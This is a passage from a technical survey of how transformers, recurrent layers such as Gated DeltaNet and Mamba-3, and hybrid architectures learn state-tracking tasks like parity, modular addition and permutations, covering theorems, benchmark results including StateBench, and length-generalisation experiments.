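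The theorem is that a model with softmax self-attention cannot meet both requirements for any nontrivial group. For example, "flip, flip" and "leave alone, leave alone" have the same effect on a light switch, so the model must give them the same output. If we put another "flip" in front of each, the new symbol's part of the output must also be the same in both cases. But the new symbol's position attends to the later symbols, whose keys and values differ, so its output differs.

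This applies equally to commutative and non-commutative groups, so it does not support the argument from commutativity. It is also a poor fit for state tracking because the proof requires early positions to attend to later ones, which a causal mask prevents. Sargsyan exempts causal attention with a hard boundary between the two parts.

The theorem also assumes that the output consists of separate pieces, one for each part of the input, but a state tracker outputs a single state. If outputs are combined by multiplying group elements, every correct state tracker meets both requirements. Chiang and Cholak's softmax network meets them for parity at every length.

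The claim that no setting of the weights works also has a problem. Its proof assumes that different keys lead to different outputs, which is false if the value matrix is zero. A more general version in the same paper covers only generic weights, which excludes special cases like this one. A proof assistant checked the abstract conflict between the requirements, but not the step that applies it to softmax.

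In the paper's experiments, models drew loops around two joined circles, with each symbol naming the circle to trace next. They trained on sequences of up to two symbols. At ten symbols, the transformer put 14% of the pieces on the correct circle, and a recurrent network 11%. A model that drew each piece separately and joined them got 100% by construction. The recurrent network also fails the theorem's requirements because earlier symbols affect how it draws each piece, but state tracking requires that influence.

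### How many examples each model needs

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared modular addition and permutations of five objects in over 200,000 training runs. They mainly measured how much data a model needs to work at the lengths it trains on. They compared a six-layer transformer with a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer Dense-SSM, a recurrent model that uses the matrix rule above.

They trained the models with three kinds of supervision:

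- With outcome supervision, the model gives only the final total.
- With chain of thought, it reads the whole list and then writes the running totals, which it can read as it goes.
- With aligned supervision, it gives the running total at each number, but cannot read its earlier answers.

The minimal sample size, N*, is the smallest number of training sequences with which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates, each with five random starting points) learns the task. A run has learned the task if its loss on new sequences of the trained lengths falls below 0.0001. Training sets could contain up to 16 million sequences.

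The table gives N* for lists of 2 to 20 numbers, with all lengths equally likely:

| Supervision | Parity, transformer | Parity, LSTM | Modulo 5, transformer | Modulo 5, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | not learned | 64 | not learned | not learned |
| Chain of thought | 744 | 13.4K | 1.7K | 68.1K |
| Aligned | 2K | 2 | 2M | 80 |

For addition modulo 5, the transformer needs over 1,000 times as many examples with aligned supervision as with chain of thought. Chain of thought lets it read its previous total and add one number, whereas aligned supervision requires it to compute each total from all the numbers so far in a single pass. The LSTM is better suited to aligned supervision because its state already holds the latest total, while chain of thought requires it to remember the whole list.

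With outcome supervision, the transformer learned parity on strings of 2 to 10 bits from 549 examples, more than a quarter of all such strings.

### Sharing a solution between lengths

The transformer learns a single length easily. With chain of thought, it needs 30 examples for addition modulo 5 if every list has ten numbers, but about 1,100 if the lists have from two to ten. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this difference with the sharing factor

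κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + ... + N*_L) / N*_joint

where N*ₙ is the minimal sample size for a model trained only on length n, and N*_joint is the minimal sample size for one model trained on all lengths from 2 to L. If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help the model learn others. If it is about 1, the model might as well learn each length separately. Below 1, separate models would need less data in total.

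The transformer with chain of thought needs 33 examples at length 5 and 30 at length 10. At about 32 examples per length, the nine lengths from 2 to 10 need 288 in total. Dividing this by 1,100 gives an estimated κ of 0.26, close to the measured 0.28. The same rough calculation gives about 7 for the LSTM with aligned supervision.

The search problem from parity with a scratchpad probably explains part of the transformer's low κ with chain of thought, since the distance back to the next number depends on the length of the list. But it can't be the whole explanation, because κ was also about 1 or lower with the other kinds of supervision, which don't have this layout.

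Another experiment shows the separation between lengths more directly. Its training set used up all the available lists of one length before adding any longer ones. There are 168,400 lists of two to four numbers modulo 20, and the transformer with chain of thought needed about 168,600 examples to learn lists of up to five. It still needed examples of length five even with almost every shorter list in its training data. The same happened modulo 5, 10 and 50.

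By contrast, the Dense-SSM with aligned supervision learned addition modulo 50 from about 2,500 examples, whether the lists had up to 5 numbers or up to 30. There are 2,500 possible pairs of numbers modulo 50, so even for long lists it needed only about as many examples as there are pairs.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested the models on lists twice as long as any in training. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the transformers scored close to 0 in every configuration, even where they had learned the trained lengths from a few dozen examples. With aligned supervision, the Dense-SSM scored close to 1 throughout, and so did the LSTM except in some runs with large moduli. With chain of thought, κ fell to about 1 for both recurrent models, and they also failed on the longer lists. High sharing and length generalisation therefore occurred together. This is a correlation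 across a few models, but a rule that applies to every length would produce both.

The results for permutations of five objects showed the same pattern. Modular addition gives the same result in any order, so it should have been an exception if the main obstacle were that sums ignore order. Order may still add difficulty, but this experiment can't isolate its effect because the two tasks also differ in the number of states and in whether the group is solvable. Addition modulo 6 and permutations of three objects would make a cleaner comparison, because both have six states and are solvable.

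Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of solution each architecture tends to learn. A recurrent model can access earlier inputs only through its current state, so it has to update that state at every step. A transformer can attend to the whole input and compute the answer in a different way for each length.

*Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) supports this explanation with models that combine attention and recurrence. When attention trained from the start, these models learned shortcuts. Delaying attention training, with the same components, prevented the shortcuts and preserved state tracking.

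### What trained transformers do with permutations

The sample sizes do not reveal what a transformer computes. Li and colleagues looked inside models that had learned to compose permutations of three or five objects. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a language model with 12 layers, and trained it on 900,000 sequences of 100 permutations, with the correct state as the label at every position. They considered four possible algorithms:

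| Algorithm | Method | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | applies one update per layer | grows in proportion to length |
| Parallel | uses a fixed-depth shortcut, such as the two counters for three cups | fixed, but only for solvable groups |
| Associative | combines neighbouring stretches, as in doubling | 7 for 100 updates |
| Parity-associative | finds whether the result is odd or even, then works out the rest by an associative method | also grows with the logarithm of length |

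A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce, and even otherwise. Whether the final permutation is odd depends only on how many odd permutations the sequence contains, not on their order. So the parity-associative algorithm separates out a part of the answer that doesn't depend on order.

#### Interventions

To distinguish these algorithms, Li and colleagues took a sequence and made a copy with a different first permutation. They ran the model on the copy, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at the first t positions with those from a run on the original sequence. Then they checked whether the model gave the original answer.

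In the eight-swap doubling network from the second section, restoring the answer requires the first position at the input, the first two after layer 1, and the first four after layer 2. With the sequential algorithm, the number of positions would grow by only one per layer. In the trained models, it grew exponentially with depth, as expected with doubling.

Some models also had a middle region where restoring the vectors recovered part of the answer but left its parity (odd or even) wrong. This is evidence that these models compute parity separately and use it in their predictions.

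#### Probes and attention patterns

Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read the current state from the model's vectors. Each additional layer made the state readable for much longer sequences. In the parity-associative models, an early layer already revealed whether the state was odd or even. At that layer, the classifier for three objects gave the correct state a probability of about one third, as expected if the layer contained only the state's parity, since three of the six permutations are odd and three are even.

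The same models had early heads that attended almost entirely to odd permutations. For three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while the highest-scoring head in an associative model did so at 3%. In the associative models, attention formed a tree in which later layers connected positions further apart.

Each algorithm must produce its pattern, but the pattern does not prove that a model follows the algorithm exactly. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or of a purely parallel one, even for permutations of three objects, where a fixed-depth solution exists.

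#### Which algorithm a model learns

Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different algorithms. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm, while randomly initialized ones usually learned the parity-associative algorithm. GPT-2 models split about evenly, and model size had little effect.

Earlier training could change which algorithm a model learned. Training models first to predict whether the result was odd or even pushed them towards the parity-associative algorithm, even when they were pretrained Pythia models. Models that started from random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, where each topic favoured certain permutations. Predicting random permutations had no such effect.

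### Where the learned solutions stop working

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, then dropped steeply. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. In the parity-associative models, the odd-or-even part of the state, which doesn't depend on order, stayed correct after the full state had started to go wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that these models compute the rest of the state by a brittle method, possibly memorisation.

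In a related experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on permutations of three objects, first with 10 updates, then 25, 50 and 100. All five handled 25 updates. At 50, the two associative models extended their solution, but the three parity-associative models did not. Because the models also trained on the longer sequences, the experiment measures how easily further training extends a solution, not length generalisation.

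The drop near the trained length is consistent with the doubling construction. Pythia's 12 layers could in principle track 4,096 updates, but as in the parity tests, training on shorter sequences does not require the model to learn the longer attention distances.

Shallower transformers can fail even at trained lengths, as those with two and six layers did on permutations of five objects in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026). Reusing a block of layers helps, but accuracy still falls as sequences get longer. In the same paper, a transformer that applied one block once per symbol got 68.2% right at length 40 and 0% at length 1,000. On another state-tracking task, *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) trained models on 2 to 10 operations and tested them on 20 to 40. Transformers with reused blocks reached 35.1%, while much larger ones with a fixed number of layers stayed at 0%.

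In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 even permutations of five objects. They also trained a separate small network to learn the update rule by predicting the transformer's next internal vector from the current vector and the next symbol. The transformer failed on sequences of 36 permutations, as did a two-layer transformer trained directly on that length. The small network, applied once per symbol, was more than 95% accurate. It used the transformer only to process the first symbol and had less than half as many parameters. It was also trained on sequences of 12 permutations, but it had to learn an update that it could repeat.

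## StateBench: attention compared with recurrent layers

The small network at the end of the last section still worked at three times its training length because it applied one learned update repeatedly. A recurrent layer builds this repetition into a language model. StateBench, a 2026 benchmark, compares attention with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet on the same state-tracking problems. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh introduced Gated DeltaNet in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024).

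### How Gated DeltaNet updates its state

Like attention, a Gated DeltaNet layer computes a query, a key and a value from each input. But instead of keeping them all, it carries forward a single matrix S, which it updates at step t by the rule

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, and the key kₜ has length 1. The gate αₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the write strength βₜ also depend on the input. The layer's output is Sₜᵀqₜ.

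The matrix works like a table in which keys select rows. Suppose α = 1 and k = (1, 0), which selects the first row. With β = 1, the first term empties that row and the second writes v into it. With β = 0, the state is multiplied by the identity, so nothing changes. One layer can therefore solve flip-flop for any gap length by using β = 1 for writes and β = 0 for ignored symbols. Setting the gate α near 0 clears the whole table at once.

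Without the gate and the erasing term, the update would be Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ. This is attention without the softmax, and its sum does not depend on order. In Gated DeltaNet, each input multiplies everything stored so far. If Aₜ is the matrix for step t and bₜ the new entry, two steps give

S₂ = A₂A₁S₀ + A₂b₁ + b₂

The second input changes what the first one stored, but not the other way round, so exchanging the two inputs generally changes the result.

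The disadvantage of recurrent layers is their fixed-size memory. Attention keeps every key and value, while a table with 128 rows can hold at most 128 entries without their keys interfering. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) attributes recurrent layers' worse recall of details from a long text to this limit, and combines them with attention layers.

### Swapping two stored values

Let e₁ and e₂ be the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose the two rows of the table hold x = 4 and y = 2. To swap these values, the layer uses the key k = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, a write strength of 2, a gate of 1 and a value of zero. The matrix kkᵀ has the rows (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2). Subtracting twice this matrix from the identity gives a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying the state by it gives x = 2 and y = 4. In a larger table, the key has zeros for all other rows, so the swap doesn't change those rows.

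This key picks out the difference between the two values. With β = 1, the update removes the difference, so x and y both become 3 and the information about which was larger is lost. With β = 2, the update removes the difference twice, which reverses it. The original Gated DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it cannot swap the values. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proposed the wider range, which requires no extra computation, in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024).

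Trained layers usually compute β as twice a sigmoid, which never reaches 2. With β = 1.9, the swap turns 4 and 2 into 2.1 and 3.9. Each swap shrinks the difference between the two values by 10%, so about 0.5% of it is left after 50 swaps. A recurrent layer can therefore also learn an update that works at trained lengths but fails on longer sequences.

One step of Gated DeltaNet makes at most one swap. Rearranging five objects can take four swaps, so a single layer cannot apply every permutation in one step.

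### Negative eigenvalues and parity

An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies certain vectors. The matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies k by 1 − β and leaves every vector perpendicular to k unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1. The swap turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so it has an eigenvalue of −1.

An eigenvalue of −1 is enough to track parity. The state starts at 1, is multiplied by −1 for each one in the string, and stays the same for each zero. For the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, the successive states are −1, 1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means that the number of ones is odd. The state only takes two values, so this works at any length.

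Non-negative eigenvalues don't allow this alternation. Suppose each 1 in the string changes a single number h to ah + b, where a is the eigenvalue. If a is at least 0 but below 1, h approaches a fixed value. If a is 1, h stays the same or moves by the same amount each time, and if a is greater than 1, h usually grows towards positive or negative infinity. A computer with limited precision eventually stores the same value of h at consecutive steps.

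Grazzi and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A linear recurrent network with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can solve parity at every length only if at least one of its matrices has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. Counting modulo 3 requires non-real eigenvalues, such as those of a rotation by 120 degrees, because real eigenvalues allow at most an alternation between two values. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, so a layer that applies two reflections per step can count modulo any number.

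Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on 40 to 256. DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the gate, and Mamba is a recurrent model that multiplies each component of its state by a separate number. On this scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1:

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | | 0.022 | 0.031 |
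| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

These are the best of three runs. The parity results match the theorem exactly.

### An exception that depends on rounding

The proof treats each multiplication as exact. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which introduced StateBench, constructs a Gated DeltaNet layer that avoids the limit by rounding.

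The layer uses β = 1 and the key (−3/5, 4/5). Its matrix has the rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25, with eigenvalues 0 and 1. The computer stores numbers as multiples of 1/25 and rounds every product to the nearest one. In units of 1/25, the state alternates between (9, 8) and (10, 7):

| State | New first component | New second component | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | 5.76 + 3.84, rounded to 6 + 4 | 4.32 + 2.88, rounded to 4 + 3 | (10, 7) |
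| (10, 7) | 6.4 + 3.36, rounded to 6 + 3 | 4.8 + 2.52, rounded to 5 + 3 | (9, 8) |

With exact arithmetic, the state would move from (9, 8) to (9.6, 7.2) and stay there. Rounding lets the layer compute whether a string of a's has even length, although none of its eigenvalues is negative. A similar construction works with ordinary rounding to two decimal places.

The paper also gives an example with exact arithmetic. One symbol multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and another by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Each matrix has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but repeatedly applying one and then the other cycles through six states. Gated DeltaNet cannot form these matrices, so the example applies only to more general recurrent models.

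### Four kinds of assignment

In StateBench, a model reads a list of variable assignments and must give the variables' final values. The four levels follow the building blocks of the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition: memories that can be written only once, memories that can be overwritten, modulo-p counters, and finally non-solvable groups.

To generate a problem, the benchmark starts with the hardest level, which mixes swaps with assignments of new constants. It then rewrites the same program for the other three levels, so that the number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same. For example, suppose b starts at 11, d at 59 and a temporary variable t at 81, and the program then swaps b and d. With numbers taken modulo 100, the four versions are:

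| Level | Typical line of code | Version of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | `let x = 4` | `t = 81; d = 59; b = 11` |
| Overwriting | `var x = 4`, later `x = 2` | `t = 59; d = 11; b = 59` |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` | `t = t + 78; d = d + 52; b = b + 48` |
| Swaps | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | `t = d; d = b; b = t` |

At the constants level, each line repeats the variable's starting value, so nothing changes. At the overwriting level, only the latest assignment to a variable matters. At the self-reference and swap levels, a value can depend on a long chain of earlier assignments. The longest chain has about 21,000 assignments for self-reference and 32,000 for swaps.

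The benchmark also measures sensitivity, defined here as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. The median is 0.08 for constants and overwriting, 0.76 for self-reference and 0.75 for swaps. Samples from CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand Python code, cluster at very high and very low sensitivities, which suggests that ordinary programs contain both kinds of problem.

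### Models trained on StateBench

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on programs of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on programs of up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest training length. A model had to pick the correct final state out of five, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

The comparison covered two transformers, two Gated DeltaNet models and two hybrids that combine Gated DeltaNet with NoPE attention. In both the Gated DeltaNet pair and the hybrid pair, one model had write strengths up to 1 and the other up to 2.

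| Model | Constants and overwriting | Self-reference | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE transformer | learned, but accuracy falls as soon as programs exceed 256 assignments | fails on longer programs | not fully learned even at trained lengths |
| RoPE transformer | learned, and holds up to about ten times the trained length | fails on longer programs | not fully learned even at trained lengths |
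| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | perfect up to 64,000 | perfect up to 64,000 | learned, but accuracy falls immediately beyond 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | perfect up to 64,000 | perfect up to 64,000 | learned, and holds up to about ten times the trained length |
| Hybrids | nearly perfect up to 64,000 | nearly perfect up to 64,000 | β up to 2 holds for longer than β up to 1 |

Adding attention to a recurrent model therefore did little harm, and each hybrid performed much like its recurrent layers alone. Among the transformers, those with RoPE generalized to longer sequences than those with NoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite ranking on mostly arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

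Within the swaps level, all the models did worse on programs with higher sensitivity. Training on programs in order of increasing sensitivity gave only the RoPE transformer a slight improvement, and only at trained lengths.

### Where the results depart from theory

The transformers' errors on overwriting are expected because that level includes flip-flop, which has no C-RASP program. The constants level has one, which checks whether `x = 4` has occurred by counting its occurrences and testing whether the count is at least 1. The theory therefore predicts that a transformer without positional encoding (NoPE) can generalise on this level, but the NoPE model's accuracy fell as soon as the test programs were longer than those in training.

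The StateBench paper does not explain this failure. The theory's guarantee applies to an idealised learner whose attention scores grow with log n, and the tests on 125 languages used the best of many runs. These differences make the results compatible, but nobody has tested whether either difference caused the errors.

Simple dilution is not an obvious cause either. At the constants level, each variable's value appears repeatedly throughout the program, so a longer program has more positions with the right answer as well as more competing positions.

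Gated DeltaNet did better than expected on self-reference. Its write strengths go no higher than 1, so its eigenvalues are never negative, yet it was perfect on programs of 64,000 assignments. This result prompted the search for the rounding exception. The construction proves that such a layer can alternate between states, but the paper does not show that the trained models use this construction. It also leaves open whether these layers can express every solvable problem.

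Recurrent models did worse on swaps than they theoretically could. Fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet with write strengths up to 2 can express every finite automaton, but the trained model stopped generalising at about 2,500 assignments.

Other experiments show the same gap between what these layers can express and what they learn. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained models to compose 128 permutations and tested them on 512. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 scored 45.0% on permutations of three objects (guessing would give about 16.7%), 12.0% on four (about 4.2%) and 1.3% on five (about 0.8%). The paper's own model did better, but its accuracy on five objects was also low.

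In *M²RNN* (2026), a model that applies two reflections per step had enough expressive power to track three objects. It was trained on sequences of 128 permutations and stayed nearly perfect up to 256, but failed on longer sequences. Two non-linear recurrent networks were at least 99.5% accurate up to 512, the longest length tested.

Recurrent models track permutations much better when every input is a single swap. Grazzi and colleagues found that a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues fully learned to track five objects through single swaps. When the inputs could be any permutation, none of their models got a whole sequence right even at length 30. The main model in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tracked 256 swaps of five objects with 97.3% accuracy, against 0.85% for a transformer. With arbitrary permutations, no model in that comparison averaged above 1.5%. Both versions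 of the task have the same 120 states and are equally sensitive to order, but they differ in how much the model has to do at each step.

### Pretrained and commercial models

The StateBench researchers also tested models that had trained on ordinary text and code. They wrote each problem in six formats:

- variable assignments in code
- instructions for copying spreadsheet cells
- cubes painted the same colour as other cubes
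- people moving between rooms
- status lights changing colour
- "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, as in the long-context test RULER

The open models included Olmo-3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and Olmo-3-Hybrid, which is the same size but also has Gated DeltaNet layers. Smaller models had 275 million or 2.7 billion parameters. All of them were trained mostly on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, then on texts of up to 64,000 in a final stage. The researchers tested them on up to 128,000 tokens and counted each model's result in its best format.

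All the models did well on constants except the smallest transformer, which fell to chance beyond 8,000 tokens. On overwriting, the two 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and accuracy fell with length even within the first 8,000 tokens. On swaps, every model was at chance at every length, so recurrent layers with negative eigenvalues did not help there when the model had no training on the task.

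The models did much better on the RULER format than on the same problem written as spreadsheet instructions. On constants, small models were close to perfect in the RULER format and close to chance in the spreadsheet format. A low score in a single format can therefore reflect trouble with the wording as well as with state tracking.

The commercial models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all from September 2026. They had to write out the final values instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on constants and overwriting. On self-reference and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance at between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, which is very roughly 400 to 4,000 assignments at 15 to 25 tokens each. These two levels are the highly sensitive ones, and self-reference contains only solvable problems.

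### Ordered products inside attention

Attention can also use products of matrices. In *PaTH Attention*, the score between a query at position i and a key at position j is

kⱼᵀ Hⱼ₊₁Hⱼ₊₂...Hᵢ qᵢ

where each H has the form I − βwwᵀ, as in Gated DeltaNet, with a vector w and a strength β that depend on the token at that position. RoPE fits the same formula if every H is the same rotation, whatever the token is.

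These products let one attention layer track the ball in the first section's example. Suppose a start marker has the key (1, 0, 0), meaning the ball is under cup 1, and each swap's matrix exchanges the corresponding components of the key. "Swap 1 and 2, swap 2 and 3" turns the key into (0, 1, 0) and then (0, 0, 1), so it matches a query for cup 3. In the opposite order, the first swap leaves the key unchanged and the second turns it into (0, 1, 0), which matches a query for cup 2. A single layer of ordinary attention without positional information gave the same answer for both orders.

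*PaTH Attention* proves that one PaTH layer with two heads and precision that grows with log n can solve a problem as hard as any in NC¹. Ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot do this unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. PaTH was also trained to decide whether a sequence of even permutations of five objects returns them to their starting order, and it reached 90% accuracy with fewer layers than the other kinds of attention.

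The researchers then trained language models with 760 million parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens. Predictions by the RoPE model got abruptly worse beyond that length, while those by the PaTH model stayed stable up to about 32,000 tokens. On RULER, which includes a variable-tracking task, the average scores were:

| Position encoding | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
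| RoPE | 35.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PaTH | 44.6 | 34.8 | 18.7 |
| PaTH with the Forgetting Transformer's gates | 42.3 | 34.0 | 22.6 |

PaTH preserves order but does not remove dilution. Its matrices never lengthen a key vector, so its scores stay within a fixed range and the bound of Veličković and colleagues still applies. PaTH can also become numerically unstable when β is close to 2. In the 16-bit format that many models use, rounding can then push an eigenvalue below −1, and repeated multiplication makes the numbers grow without limit. The software therefore has to keep β slightly below 2.

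*Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) keeps attention and recurrence separate. A small recurrent part updates its state by hₜ = M(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, with one matrix for each symbol, and passes the state to every attention layer. Because this part depends only on the input symbols, the model can compute all the recurrent states in parallel before the attention layers start. Mohri proves that the combination can recognise every regular language.

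### Mamba-3 and permutations

Mamba-2, an earlier recurrent model, multiplies its whole state by one number between 0 and 1 at each step, so its state can only fade. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) added rotations whose angle depends on the input. Rotating the state by 180 degrees for each 1 in the string tracks parity, and rotating it by 72 degrees for each unit adds modulo 5. Mamba-3 solved such arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without the rotations did no better than guessing.

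Rotations in a fixed plane give the same result in any order, so they do not help with permutations. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, Fujii and Yamakita (2026) therefore added the term −βkkᵀ from Gated DeltaNet. Two such updates commute exactly when their keys are parallel or perpendicular, which fits swaps well. "Swap 1 and 2" and "swap 3 and 4" can happen in either order, and their keys are perpendicular. Order does matter for "swap 1 and 2" and "swap 2 and 3", whose keys are neither parallel nor perpendicular.

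They trained the models on up to 64 inputs, either numbers to add modulo 5 or swaps of neighbours among five objects. The scores are averages over three runs and count only the final state:

| Model | Modulo 5, 64 numbers | 64 swaps | 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, one block | 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 100% | 52.9% | 2.3% |
| Mamba-3 with the added term, one block | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
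| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 84.4% | 100% | 100% |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections per step | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Gated DeltaNet did worse on addition, where order doesn't matter, than on swaps, where it does. The theory of Grazzi and colleagues suggests this is because a swap is a single reflection, while adding modulo 5 in one layer needs a rotation, which takes two reflections. For these layers, a task's difficulty depends on how well its update fits the matrices the layer can apply, so a task where order matters can be easier.

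In a separate comparison over five runs, Fujii and Yamakita tested longer sequences of swaps, with and without Mamba-3's original rotations:

| Mamba-3 with the added term | 128 swaps | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rotations | 99.8% | 82.7% | 55.3% | 19.6% | 3.2% |
| Without rotations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 67.3% |

They suggest that the rotations make each update depend on how far the state has already turned, which is unrelated to the swap itself. Removing the rotations did not make every run reliable. At 2,048 swaps, individual runs without them scored from 4.5% to 100%.

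The same researchers also built a shell game with five cups. The model receives the ball's starting position, then only the coordinates of the moving cups, and has to identify the cup that holds the ball at the end. The speed of the swaps and the pauses between them vary at random. After training on up to 16 swaps, Mamba-3 with the added term made no errors up to 48 swaps and was right 87.8% of the time at 128. Without the rotations, it reached 95.7% at 128. Gated DeltaNet averaged 23.7% at that length and DeltaProduct 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Both had been almost perfect on 128 swaps when each swap was a single symbol.

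## Writing out or repeating the state update

An ordinary transformer can also update its state one step at a time, either by writing each state into its output or by applying the same layers repeatedly. In both cases it can learn one update and reuse it, as a recurrent layer does.

### One written step

Suppose boxes A to E hold a book, a cat, a hat, a dog and an apple, and the input lists three swaps. A model that uses chain of thought writes the contents of all five boxes after each swap:

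| Swap | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | book | cat | hat | dog | apple |
| E and A | apple | cat | hat | dog | book |
| A and B | cat | apple | hat | dog | book |
| E and C | cat | apple | book | dog | hat |

To write the last row, the model needs only the row above it and the third swap. Attention copies both, and the feedforward network exchanges the contents of E and C. The model doesn't need the earlier swaps because the row above already includes their combined effect. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore express the result of any number of permutations of five objects if it writes one step per update.

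The model still has to find the third swap. The previous row is always the same distance back, but the next swap gets farther away with every step because a written row takes more tokens than a swap. A model trained on up to 32 swaps has also never had to read a 33rd. Ebrahimi and colleagues found this random-access problem in parity. In their sample-size experiments, models trained with chain of thought also shared little of what they learned between lengths.

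Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write the full state after every swap, in sequences of up to 32 swaps. It got every box right in 100% of sequences at 32 swaps, 35.6% at 64, 3.1% at 128 and 0.8% at 256, the same rate as guessing one of the 120 arrangements at random. These scores don't show whether the model read the wrong swaps or applied the right ones incorrectly.

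### Finding the next update by name

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, November 2025) proved that gradient descent can find a step-by-step solution that works beyond the trained lengths. A different group proved the length theorem for C-RASP.

In their task, each update names the variable it starts from and the one it produces. For example, with numbers modulo 6, the input might contain b = a + 2 and c = b + 5, followed by the starting value a = 3. The model writes b = 5 and then c = 4. After writing b = 5, it can find the next update by looking for the clause with b on the right. The names therefore serve the same purpose as the matching words in the parity experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues. When the researchers shuffled the clauses in a trained model's input, its attention still followed the names.

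The proof concerns a transformer with one layer and no positional encoding, trained in two stages:

1. The model trains on chains with a single update. The input then contains only the two clauses it needs, so evenly spread attention is good enough, and the feedforward network learns to apply the update.
2. The researchers freeze the feedforward network and train attention on longer chains, starting with two updates. Attention learns to concentrate on the clause with the next update and the latest written state.

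The update and the state occupy separate parts of the vector, so adding them together loses neither.

The feedforward network works the same way at every length, so dilution of attention limits how well the model handles longer inputs. Suppose irrelevant clauses get a 1% share of the attention after training. With 32 times as many irrelevant clauses, that share grows to about 24%. If the share starts at 0.01%, it grows to only 0.3%.

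### Cyclic and symmetric actions

Huang and colleagues call a set of updates simply transitive if exactly one update leads from any state to any other. Addition modulo 6, a cyclic group action, is an example, since only adding 3 takes 2 to 5. For such tasks, they prove that training on one and two updates concentrates attention on the relevant clauses, with the share going to irrelevant ones shrinking as a power of the vocabulary size d. The model is then almost always right on chains of up to about dᶜ updates, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

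In their symmetric task, each update can be any permutation of a set of objects, but the state is the location of only one object. Of the 120 permutations of five objects, 24 move an object from place 2 to place 5. The model can therefore read the wrong clause and still get the right answer, which weakens the training signal for sharper attention. The proof guarantees only that irrelevant clauses get less than a small fixed share of the attention, which is enough to double the length the model can handle.

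Wrong clauses that happen to give the right answer can't be the whole explanation. A random permutation of five objects gives the right next location one time in five, and a random number modulo 6 gives the right next state nearly as often, one time in six. In the proof, the feedforward network also learns to weight the update and the state about equally for addition, but to give the update much more weight for permutations. That extra weight makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

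The distinction also does not depend on whether order matters. If the state were the arrangement of all five objects, exactly one permutation would lead from any arrangement to any other, so the same group would be simply transitive even though it is non-commutative.

In the experiments, a one-layer model trained on chains of five updates modulo 6 was nearly perfect up to 160 updates, 32 times the training length. The model for permutations of five objects worked only up to a small multiple of its training length. When Huang and colleagues tested it on 10 and 20 updates, its attention to the next update got weaker at later steps. The modulo-6 model showed no comparable decline.

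### Training on the model's own chains

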